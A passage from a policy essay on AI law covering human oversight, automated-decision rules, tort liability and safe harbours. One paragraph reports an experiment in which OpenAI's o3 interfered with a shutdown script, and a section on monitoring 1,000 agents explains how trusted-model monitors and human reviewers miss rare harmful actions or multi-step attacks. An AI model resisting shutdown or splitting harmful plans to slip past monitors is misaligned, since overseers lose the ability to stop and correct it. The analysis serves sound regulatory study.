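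The court did not say how strongly a score must influence a bank's decision for the ruling to apply. The case was easy because the German court that referred it had found that banks almost always refused low scorers. It would have been harder if the banks had read low scorers' files and lent to 40 per cent of them. The ruling also does not make a developer responsible merely for building a model that a bank later uses for scoring, since SCHUFA itself had scored a particular person.

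Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection regulators said in 2018 that a company can't avoid the article by having an employee approve results as a formality, and that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change them. The UK has since added a similar test to its version of the law, which treats a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement".

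Cancelling a welfare benefit has a legal effect. Refusing an online credit application is the GDPR's example of a similarly significant effect, but a film recommendation would not qualify.

Even then, a company may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

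A human can enter the process before or after the decision, and a quick review beforehand can leave an applicant with fewer rights than no review at all. If software alone refuses a loan, the applicant can demand that a person look at the refusal. But if an employee with real authority spent three minutes on the file beforehand, Article 22 doesn't apply, and the applicant has no right under it to a second look.

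Legislators elsewhere copied the article anyway, but only into automated-decision laws. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park 2023) describes this copying in many jurisdictions, including American states.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to EU data laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) shows the proposed wording, under which a company may make automated decisions "only where" one of the three exceptions applies. This would replace the wording that gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions. The contract exception would apply even if a human could have made the decision.

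The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. That change has little formal effect, because a rule that allows something only under three conditions forbids the same things as a ban with those three exceptions. The change to the contract clause would matter more. Regulators have read "necessary" narrowly, so a lender can't rely on the clause if it has a less intrusive way to reach the same result. Under the Commission's wording, a lender with enough staff to read every application could still treat automated refusals as necessary.

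EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the Council's February text appeared to have dropped the change to Article 22's structure. The May draft, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored part of that change. It keeps the person's right and the three safeguards, but its recital still says that a company may automate a decision that a human could also take.

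The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament doesn't have a position yet, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Negotiations can't start until Parliament has a position, so Article 22 is unchanged since its adoption in 2016.

### From a right to a design requirement

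Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems even if nobody complains or knows about the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and must either build in the necessary measures or specify measures for the deployer to take.

Under the article, the people assigned to oversight must understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice when it behaves strangely. They must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For most systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

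Article 14 of the EU AI Act is a better candidate for borrowing than Article 22 of the GDPR, because it doesn't depend on a person being subject to a decision. A provider could build a stop button into almost any system. But Article 14 ties oversight to the risks of a system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, so it applies to a general-purpose model only once somebody builds that model into a high-risk system.

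Article 14 also assumes that a person with the right training and interface will notice a machine's mistakes.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

Ben Green examined that claim in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a review of 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and some demanded "meaningful" human input. Green compared the policies with experimental research and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. They struggle to judge how accurate the software's advice is, and they override good advice as well as bad. Green also argued that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision.

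A later experiment shows how large the effect can be among trained professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating that they were told was from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

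| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was correct | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The left-hand column matters too. Suppose the system had been right 95 times in 100 and the very experienced radiologists had behaved in the same way. They would have corrected about two of its five errors and introduced about 17 of their own. (The scale is fine-grained, so some of those errors would have been minor.)

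*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help where people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better. This is awkward for any law that prescribes human review indefinitely, because models keep improving and may come to outperform their reviewers at more tasks.

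Some evidence suggests that human review can limit the effect of a system's errors. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses software to score reports of child neglect. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists it as an example of algorithmic discrimination, because its developers trained it only on families who used public services. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how the county's call screeners responded when a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. The screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

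The most likely explanation is that the screeners had information the score didn't contain, because they had heard the caller describe what was happening to the child. Dratsch's radiologists had the same image that the AI had supposedly read. A reviewer who sees only what the machine saw, or only what it reports, has much less to go on in catching its mistakes than one with a separate source of information. Toronto's beach officials, who never overrode their software, may have had no other information to check its predictions against on a given morning.

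### Testing the overseer

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways a regulator could tell good oversight from bad. An auditor could use a checklist with items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether somebody has told the overseer about automation bias. Or the auditor could run an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time, and record whether they detect faulty outputs and override them correctly.

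The checklist takes few resources, but a company could tick every item and still have overseers who approve everything. The radiologists in Dratsch's study would probably have passed it. Experiments measure how well people actually oversee the system, but they need staff trained in psychology, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another or after a system update. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding experiments where its results are unclear. They also warn that without concrete standards, a company can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. Their position paper reports no trial of either method.

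Organisations can routinely test human reviewers, at little expense, by planting known errors in their work. Airport security systems insert fictional images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners watch, and record how many the screeners find. A lender could similarly plant altered files among its loan applications. If a reviewer caught 50 of 100 planted errors, the true detection rate would probably lie between 40 and 60 per cent, which is precise enough to show that the reviewer misses about half the errors. The test works as long as the planted errors resemble real ones. A bank can meet this condition because it knows what a wrong income figure looks like, but it may be harder to meet for a frontier model, whose monitoring staff may be looking for a failure that has never happened.

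### Three meanings of oversight

Laws use the term "human oversight" for at least three arrangements: a person reviews a decision about an individual, an operator can stop a running system, or an institution, such as a regulator, can limit what a company develops or releases. These arrangements require different people with different knowledge, and a law can provide for one without the others.

| | Reviewing a decision | Stopping a system | Limiting development |
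|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Loan officer, caseworker | Operator or developer's staff | Regulator, or a board with real authority |
| When | Before or after a decision about a person | While the system runs | Before training or release |
| What they must know | The facts of the case | That something is going wrong | What the model could do |
| Typical failure | Approving everything | Acting too late, or missing some copies | Relying on the developer's own account |
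| Examples | GDPR Article 22; Colorado's 2026 statute | AI Act Article 14; SB 1047's shutdown clause | SB 1047's release ban; MONITOR Act |

Article 14 spans two columns, since it requires both the power to disregard an output and the power to halt the system.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a covered model, halting the training and every copy of the model they controlled, including modified ones. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers. The bill would also have required developers to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, a sensible precaution if hospitals or power companies come to depend on a model. Copies outside the developer's control were exempt from the shutdown requirement. This was realistic,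 because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but it left the bill's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models as the only safeguard against those copies.

SB 53 contains no shutdown requirement. It treats a model's evasion of control as a risk to assess only where the evasion could foreseeably contribute to harm that meets the statute's threshold for catastrophe. The EU's Code of Practice describes the risk without a harm threshold. It defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals among the possible causes. A model that copied itself to an outside server and then did nothing would clearly fit the Code's description, but under SB 53 the developer would first have to consider whether the copy could foreseeably contribute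 to catastrophic harm.

The Code's second draft called loss of control "loss of human oversight", using the language of Article 14 for a different problem. Article 14 addresses the risk that an overseer trusts the machine too much, while loss of control also includes cases where the machine acts against an attentive overseer.

The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act uses another familiar phrase, "meaningful human oversight", which would fit in guidance on Article 22. But the draft gives the accompanying powers to institutions. Besides its embedded evaluators, it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's December article. Neither power would involve anyone reviewing a decision about an applicant. If the phrase took on the meaning it has in data protection law, a developer might claim to comply by assigning an employee to approve a model's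 outputs, which would not limit the pace of development.

The texts show little borrowing from automated-decision law. SB 1047's shutdown clause and the stop button in Article 14 of the AI Act serve the same purpose, but emergency stops are a standard requirement for industrial machinery, and the Act grew out of EU product-safety law. AI safety researchers had also been writing about off-switches, and why a capable system might resist one, for years before either text. Their work gave California's drafters a closer source than credit-scoring law.

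Those researchers' worry is no longer purely theoretical. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that a script would soon shut down the computer they were using. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Researchers at Google DeepMind then showed that the interference disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, which suggests confusion about priorities more than a wish to survive. The cause would matter little to an operator whose stop button failed. The model is now old, and the rates are weak evidence about current models, but the experiment shows that a law should require developers to test a shutdown mechanism on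 the model it is meant to stop.

### A thousand agents

Human review faces a harder problem when a system takes more actions than people can practically read. Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents, each taking one action every ten seconds, such as editing a file, sending a message or running a program. Together they take 360,000 actions an hour. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each action could check 120 an hour, so the company would need 3,000 reviewers working at any time.

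Thirty reviewers could check a random 1 per cent of the agents' actions. That is enough to estimate how often the agents make ordinary mistakes, but a single disastrous action would have a 99 per cent chance of going unreviewed.

A second AI model could check every action and pass only the suspicious ones to human reviewers. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in *AI Control* (2023), with a weaker but more trusted model scoring a stronger model's code and people examining the most suspicious pieces. If the monitor wrongly flagged one harmless action in 1,000, it would raise 360 false alarms an hour, which three reviewers could handle. But if the agents attempted one harmful action a day, the reviewers would see about 8,640 false alarms for each real one. With three reviewers on each of three daily shifts, each reviewer would see a real alarm about once every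 nine shifts. The mammography results give little reason to expect that they would recognise it.

The company could instead require approval only for the actions that are hardest to undo, such as payments, deletions and the release of software to customers. If these make up one action in 10,000, there will be 36 an hour, which three reviewers could handle at five minutes each. Automated-decision law is most useful here for the principle in Article 22, which restricts the automation of decisions with significant effects but not of others. The same principle works for agents if a law defines significance by what an action could damage instead of by whose rights it affects.

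Reviewing actions individually fails when the harm has no single decisive step. One agent might register a web address, another might write a program that scans for weak passwords, and a third might send a routine-looking email. Each action is reversible and would pass review, but together they make up an attack. The reviewer would need to see the plan, and the agents may be the only source of information about it. In that case, the reviewer would have no independent way to check what the agents report.

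An operator can use a stop button without reading every action, but still has to decide when to press it. The team of agents takes 100 actions a second, so if the operator needs five minutes to understand an alarm and get permission to act, the agents will take another 30,000 actions in that time. Article 14's requirement of a "safe state" is also hard to meet if the agents are halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database.

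Both problems are smaller if the agents stop by default. The company could give agents permissions that expire every hour, cap what they can spend, and halt the whole team automatically when the monitor raises a serious alarm. People would then have time to decide whether to restart it. A regulator could test these controls before the team began work by planting harmful actions and measuring how long the system took to halt. Article 14 already contains the right general rule, that oversight should match a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it would apply to these agents only if they worked on one of the Act's high-risk uses.

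The institution asks whether the company should run 1,000 agents with these permissions at all. It can ask this without reading individual actions, however many agents there are. But to answer, it needs evidence about what the agents can do. That evidence comes from the evaluations and audits discussed earlier and has the same weaknesses.

### The case for human control, and the person who takes the blame

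Human review can be worth requiring even if reviewers make mistakes. A person can notice that a case is unlike anything the designers had in mind, as the Allegheny screeners apparently did. Someone who has been refused a benefit may also reasonably want to put their case to a human being, whatever the error rates are. Human control has a further use for frontier models, because their worst failures may be ones nobody has foreseen. A rule against a particular danger has to name it in advance, whereas the ability to stop a system or delay its release is also useful against unforeseen dangers.

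The requirement also causes delay, which can be a benefit. A company that must keep its agents at a pace its staff can supervise will expand their use more slowly and find some of its mistakes while they are small. This argument is weaker if competitors elsewhere face no such limit.

One objection to human oversight is that the human may be there mainly to take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A nominal overseer absorbs responsibility to protect the company and its technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

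In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving, and had cut the number of safety operators in each car from two to one. The operator was looking at a phone. Federal investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor supervision of its operators and its failure to counter their complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and was sentenced to three years' probation.

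The operator did something wrong, but anyone who knew the research on automation bias could have predicted that some operators would stop watching a car that nearly always drove itself. Only Uber could have designed the system to guard against this. Uber would have complied that night with a rule that merely required a human in the driver's seat.

The three reviewers of the thousand agents could be blamed in the same way. If one of them dismisses the real alarm after 8,600 false ones, the company will have a record of who dismissed it and when to show investigators. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for certain unintended actions of their models, which would be one way to keep responsibility with the company.

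Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that its staff can oversee it as promised. The public could then review and reject that justification. Green wrote about government algorithms, but the proposal suits frontier developers better than Article 22 does because it doesn't require an individual decision. A developer that relied on human monitoring to justify releasing a model would have to report what share of planted attacks its monitors caught under the workload they would face in practice. If they caught 20 per cent, the developer could not count human oversight as much of a safeguard, and would have to justify release on other grounds or wait.

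## Reasonable care and safe harbours

If a developer's monitors miss an attack and it injures people, the victims can sue without an AI statute, because tort law already requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A company that fails to do so is negligent and owes its victims compensation. Colorado's 2024 act extended this duty to algorithmic discrimination, while California's SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act adapted it to catastrophes. None of those provisions took effect, so a frontier developer's general duty of care still comes from tort law.

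### Foreseeable harm and industry custom

A negligent company is normally liable only for harm it could have foreseen. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives three examples of how this might apply to a frontier developer. In the first, the developer's researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes from the test environment. In the second, a user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a criminal writes a worm with a model that the developer released without proper safeguards.

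The developer could plausibly be liable in all three cases, but the case of the criminal's worm is the hardest because someone else chose to do the harm. American courts now tend to excuse a company for other people's misuse of its product only if the misuse was unforeseeable. A frontier developer would have trouble arguing that the worm was unforeseeable, since its published framework probably describes criminals using its models for cyberattacks. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be bad policy. The answer for AI could therefore differ from state to state.

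Courts also look at what other companies do. Ignoring the industry's usual precautions is strong evidence of negligence, but following them is not a complete defence. In the best-known case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Most tug companies did not supply radios, but the court still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. This matters for frontier AI, where four or five companies competing with each other may set the industry's custom.

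### The cost of a precaution

Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the *T.J. Hooper* opinion, later expressed reasonable care as a formula. A company should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. In the formula's modern form, that average is the size of the harm multiplied by how much the precaution reduces its probability.

Suppose an extra month of testing would cost a developer $15 million and cut the chance of a $1 billion cyberattack from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. The testing is worth 0.02 × $1 billion, or $20 million, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent. If the testing cut the chance only to 3 per cent, it would be worth $10 million and the developer could reasonably skip it.

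The break-even point is a reduction of 1.5 percentage points, but nobody has a record of such attacks from which to calculate the actual reduction. The victims' expert might estimate it at 3 points and the developer's expert at 0.1. The testing would then be worth $30 million by the first estimate and $1 million by the second, and the jury would have little basis for choosing between them.

The problem gets worse as the possible loss grows. For an attack that would cost $500 billion, the testing is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the attack by one in 33,000. No experiment could distinguish a reduction that small from none, so the formula seems to justify almost any precaution that might help, including many that have no effect. A court would probably rely instead on facts it can establish, such as whether the developer looked for the danger and whether its competitors ran the test.

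Liability also stops working as a deterrent when the loss is larger than the developer can pay. Suppose the testing would halve the chance of the $500 billion loss, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, a reduction worth $250 million to the public. If the developer has only $10 billion, skipping the testing exposes it to at most $10 million in expected damages, less than the $15 million the testing costs. A developer that cared only about liability would skip a precaution worth almost 17 times its cost. For this reason, van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law as a supplement to safety regulation, though a useful one while regulation is weak.

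### Colorado's duty of care

The Colorado General Assembly's *SB205* (2024) required developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care to protect consumers" from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". Deployers had a similar duty. These duties went well beyond ordinary negligence law, which mainly covers physical injury and property damage and would seldom help someone who lost a job offer because of a biased program.

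The wording moved closer to tort law as the bill advanced. The introduced version required reasonable care to avoid discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (2024) added the reference to known or foreseeable risks. The enacted text then limited the developer's duty to risks from the system's "intended and contracted uses", so a company that sold software to screen nurses would not have to predict the effects of a customer using it to choose tenants.

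A frontier statute could not sensibly copy that limit, because no developer intends its model to help with a pathogen, and developers' terms of use forbid that use.

### The duty in frontier law

Earlier versions of SB 1047 required a developer's safety plan to "provide reasonable assurance" that it would prevent critical harm, a test that the Institute for Law & AI quotes in an argument for stricter liability. In August 2024, shortly before the final vote, legislators replaced this with a duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The change helped developers because one that did everything anyone knew how to do would have taken reasonable care, even though it might still be unable to give assurance about a poorly understood model.

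The final bill also listed factors for a court to consider, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", which is how tort law treats custom.

Both SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and the original RAISE Act would also have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This differs from a duty of care because a developer that had taken every available precaution would still have had to withhold the model if it remained dangerous. The word "unreasonable" left room to weigh the model's benefits, but neither text specified how. New York removed its prohibition in March 2026, nine months before the act was due to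 take effect.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework and forbids materially false statements, without defining what care is reasonable. A developer that promises to test whether its model helps novices grow pathogens and then skips the test breaks the law, even if the model turns out to be harmless. If the developer never promised the test and releases a dangerous model, it may not have broken SB 53, though the victims could still sue for negligence.

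| Law | What it requires | What the plaintiff or the state has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act | Reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination | The company was careless |
| SB 1047, final version | Reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk of critical harm; no release if such a risk remains | The developer was careless, or the remaining risk was unreasonable |
| RAISE Act, original version | No release if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The risk was unreasonable |
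| SB 53 | Publish a framework, follow it, make no materially false statements | The developer departed from its own framework or misled people |
| Negligence at common law | Reasonable care towards anyone foreseeably at risk | The developer was careless and caused the injury |

The duty to follow a published framework is much easier to enforce than a duty of care, because an official can compare what the company promised with what it did. Published frameworks may also strengthen negligence cases, because a victim's lawyer can compare the defendant's framework with its competitors' and ask why the defendant did less. Most large developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, but SB 53 makes publication compulsory for the companies it covers.

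This duty has a close precedent in California privacy law. A 2003 statute, the California Online Privacy Protection Act, requires websites that collect personal information to post a privacy policy and makes it unlawful to break that policy. The statute lets the company decide most of what the policy says. California's legislators would have known this statute well, but the similarity alone doesn't prove that they copied it.

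Some federal drafts have returned to a duty of care. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a March discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, which would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators also wanted a duty of care for AI companies.

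### Whether the duty came from Colorado

The dates are consistent with California borrowing the duty of reasonable care from Colorado. Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024 without the duty. Colorado's bill, which had it from the start, followed on 10 April and became law on 17 May, according to Plural. SB 1047 gained its own version three months later.

But the details point to tort law as the source. Colorado presumed that companies had used reasonable care if they met the act's other requirements, while SB 1047 had no such presumption. Unlike Colorado's act, SB 1047 compared each developer with its competitors, as a court would in a negligence case. The phrase "unreasonable risk" also has a long history in tort law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law that judges often follow, used it in 1965 to define negligence.

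The California amendment also has a more direct source. In July 2024, Anthropic wrote to Wiener proposing that, if a catastrophe occurred, the quality of a developer's safety plan should help determine whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The August amendments adopted much of this proposal.

The wording of Colorado's bill closely followed that of a Connecticut bill, which the state's Senate passed in April 2024 but its House never voted on. Legislators working on automated-decision law and those working on frontier law probably both took reasonable care from tort law, where judges had been using it for well over a century. The frontier duty therefore likely did not come from Colorado.

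### How safe harbours work

A duty of care leaves companies unsure what they must do, so legislators sometimes add a safe harbour, a rule that gives some legal protection to companies that follow a named standard. A safe harbour can accompany almost any duty, and its effect can range from a slight advantage in court to complete immunity.

Colorado's presumption was one of the milder safe harbours. In a case brought by the attorney general, a developer or deployer that had complied with the act's specific requirements would be presumed to have used reasonable care, but the attorney general could rebut this with evidence of carelessness. The act drew on outside standards in its requirements for deployers, which had to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of NIST's AI framework, the international standard ISO 42001 or an equivalent.

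The act gave companies a separate defence if they found a violation through testing, feedback or an internal review, fixed it, and otherwise followed one of the recognised standards. Ohio had used a similar approach in data security since 2018. A company there has a defence to some lawsuits over data breaches if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's on cybersecurity.

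These standards mostly describe how to manage risk and do not set an acceptable level. Under NIST's framework, an organisation identifies, measures and manages the risks of its systems, but the framework does not specify a minimum impact ratio. Two lenders could both follow it carefully and end up with ratios of 0.9 and 0.6, so it made sense for the presumption to be rebuttable.

Under Articles 53 and 55 of the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models may rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request). Following a code has a weaker legal effect than meeting the standard, because only the standard will create a presumption of conformity. The EU's Code of Practice itself states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

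Signing the Code still has practical advantages. A signatory knows what evidence the AI Office expects, and the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Meta decided in July 2025 not to sign. A provider that does not sign must show that it complies by other adequate means and may have to answer more requests for information, but refusing to sign is not in itself a breach.

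SB 53 has a different kind of safe harbour, which covers incident reporting but not the framework requirements or the ban on false statements. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow those federal rules complies with the state's incident-reporting section if it meets them, and violates SB 53 if it does not. This saves the developer from filing the same report twice.

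Other proposals offer much more protection. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act combined a conditional liability shield with a requirement to disclose information about a model's training and specifications, according to VentureBeat (2025). An Illinois bill, SB 3444, which OpenAI backed, would have protected a frontier developer from liability even when its model helped cause 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Even a careless developer would have been protected, as long as it published safety, security and transparency reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.

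### Safe harbours without a settled standard

Supporters of safe harbours argue that "reasonable care" gives an engineer little guidance. A jury deciding years later what a developer should have done will know about the disaster and may overestimate how obvious the danger was. Hyperdimensional has proposed that the companies or a standards body should set best practices, with "effective safe harbor from liability" for those that meet them. One reader of the proposal compared it with the car industry, where detailed standards already govern software safety and independent assessors check compliance.

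A safe harbour could also encourage developers to look for dangers. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main basis for developers' liability but warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating and disclosing new risks. Protecting developers that investigate thoroughly and share their findings would reduce this problem. This is the best argument for a safe harbour in frontier AI, because everyone else depends heavily on what developers discover.

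But a safe harbour needs a standard that distinguishes safe conduct from unsafe conduct. The car industry has decades of crashes to learn from, and an engineer can specify how quickly a brake must respond. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation and found that its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that "do not yet exist". If Congress gave immunity to companies that met such requirements, it would reward them for passing tests that nobody had shown to work.

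Immunity also removes liability as a reason to do more than the standard requires. Suppose the standard does not require the extra month of testing in the earlier example. A developer with full immunity would not reduce its damages by paying for that testing, however much the public would benefit. A new model might make the standard obsolete within months, and the companies protected by the standard would have a strong reason to oppose an update.

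The case against immunity is therefore stronger than the case against safe harbours generally. Under a rebuttable presumption, a developer could cite its compliance with the standard in court, but a victim could still show that the developer knew about a danger the standard did not cover. The protection could also expire after a year or two unless a regulator renewed it, and could depend on the developer sharing its test results. It makes more sense to protect a company's candour than its conduct, for example through a law that stops plaintiffs from using a promptly shared safety report as evidence of negligence but leaves the developer liable for what it did after writing the report.

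### The SAFE AI Act's liability rule

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), issued two weeks earlier, emphasised civil penalties and emergency powers. The penalties go to the government, but the draft also makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

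Unlike a care standard, this rule bases liability on the model's conduct rather than the developer's. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to collect overdue bills, and the agent breaks into a customer's bank account. In a negligence case, the customer would have to show that the developer had failed to take a reasonable precaution, probably using experts and internal documents. Under the rule as Hashim and colleagues describe it, the customer would need to show only that the agent broke in, that nobody intended it to, and that the break-in caused the loss. Evidence of careful testing would not excuse the developer.

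This resembles strict liability, under which a defendant pays for harm even if it took all due care, as the owner of an escaped tiger does. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls the choice between strict liability and liability for failing to take reasonable precautions a "core dispute" over AI agents. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model state law that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harms. A separate proposal, Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

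Strict liability avoids the worst problem with the formula for reasonable care, because no jury has to guess how much a precaution would have reduced an unknown probability. The developer makes that estimate itself, with better information, and pays if it is wrong. In response to the objection that strict liability would inhibit innovation, the Institute for Law & AI points out that developers would pay only for the harm they cause. If a model does more good than harm, it should still be worth releasing.

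That answer assumes that the developer receives most of the benefit. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to society, the developer earns $1 billion of that, and the expected harm is $2 billion. Releasing the model would bring society a net gain of $8 billion, but a strictly liable developer would expect to lose $1 billion and would not release it. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer.

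Strict liability can also give a developer less incentive to take care than negligence does when a catastrophe would bankrupt the company. Suppose again that testing costs $15 million and halves a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $500 billion loss, but that this time the developer could pay only $20 billion. Under strict liability, the testing cuts the developer's expected damages from $20 million to $10 million, which is less than the testing costs. Under a negligence rule that a court applied perfectly, a careful developer would owe nothing, so the testing would save the full $20 million, which is more than it costs. No court would apply the rule perfectly to a model whose risks nobody can measure, but the example shows why strict liability can't replace safety requirements for the largest disasters.

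Ramakrishnan suggests a compromise for cases where a model's behaviour closely resembles a serious crime. A court would let the victim's case go to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The customer whose account the agent broke into would no longer have to reconstruct the model's training, but the developer could still argue to the jury that it had taken reasonable care. This would be a smaller change than the SAFE AI Act's rule, and courts could make it without waiting for Congress.

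The word "unintended" would probably cause the most litigation. The agent that broke into the bank account is an easy case if its user wanted it only to send a polite reminder. The case would be harder if the user had told it to get the money "by any means necessary". If a terrorist asks a model for help with a pathogen and gets it, the model has done what its user intended, so the rule might not apply. The victims would then still have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

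## Dividing responsibility between developers and deployers

People harmed by an AI system often have to work out which company to sue, because one company built the system and another used it. American credit law has divided duties among such companies since 1970, and later laws on automated decisions divide them in their own ways. The EU adapted its version for general-purpose models, while the American frontier statutes put nearly all the duties on the developer.

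### The older divisions of labour

The Fair Credit Reporting Act makes each of the three parties in credit reporting responsible for something it can check. A furnisher, such as a card issuer, reports its customers' payments to a credit bureau. The bureau compiles the files and sells reports to users, such as mortgage lenders, who decide on applications. Because the bureau can't see what users do with a report, the Act requires them to certify their purpose. When a rejected applicant disputes an entry, the bureau must pass the dispute on to the furnisher.

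The GDPR's two main roles are the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. An employer that sends its payroll to an outside firm is the controller, so employees ask the employer for access or corrections. If the payroll firm started using the data to train its own product, it would become a controller for that processing. When both companies are responsible for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from either and leave them to settle their shares.

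Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system decides its intended purpose and tests the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight and keep the system's logs for at least six months (Teichmann, 2026, *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*).

| Regime | Who knows the purpose | Who holds the data | Who answers to the affected person |
|---|---|---|---|
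| Credit reporting | The user, who certifies it to the bureau | Furnisher and bureau | User for the notice of refusal; bureau and furnisher for errors |
| GDPR | Controller | Controller, or a processor on its behalf | Controller; processor for its own breaches |
| Hiring under Title VII | Employer | Employer has the outcomes; vendor has the software and its test results | Employer; vendor too if it counts as the employer's agent |
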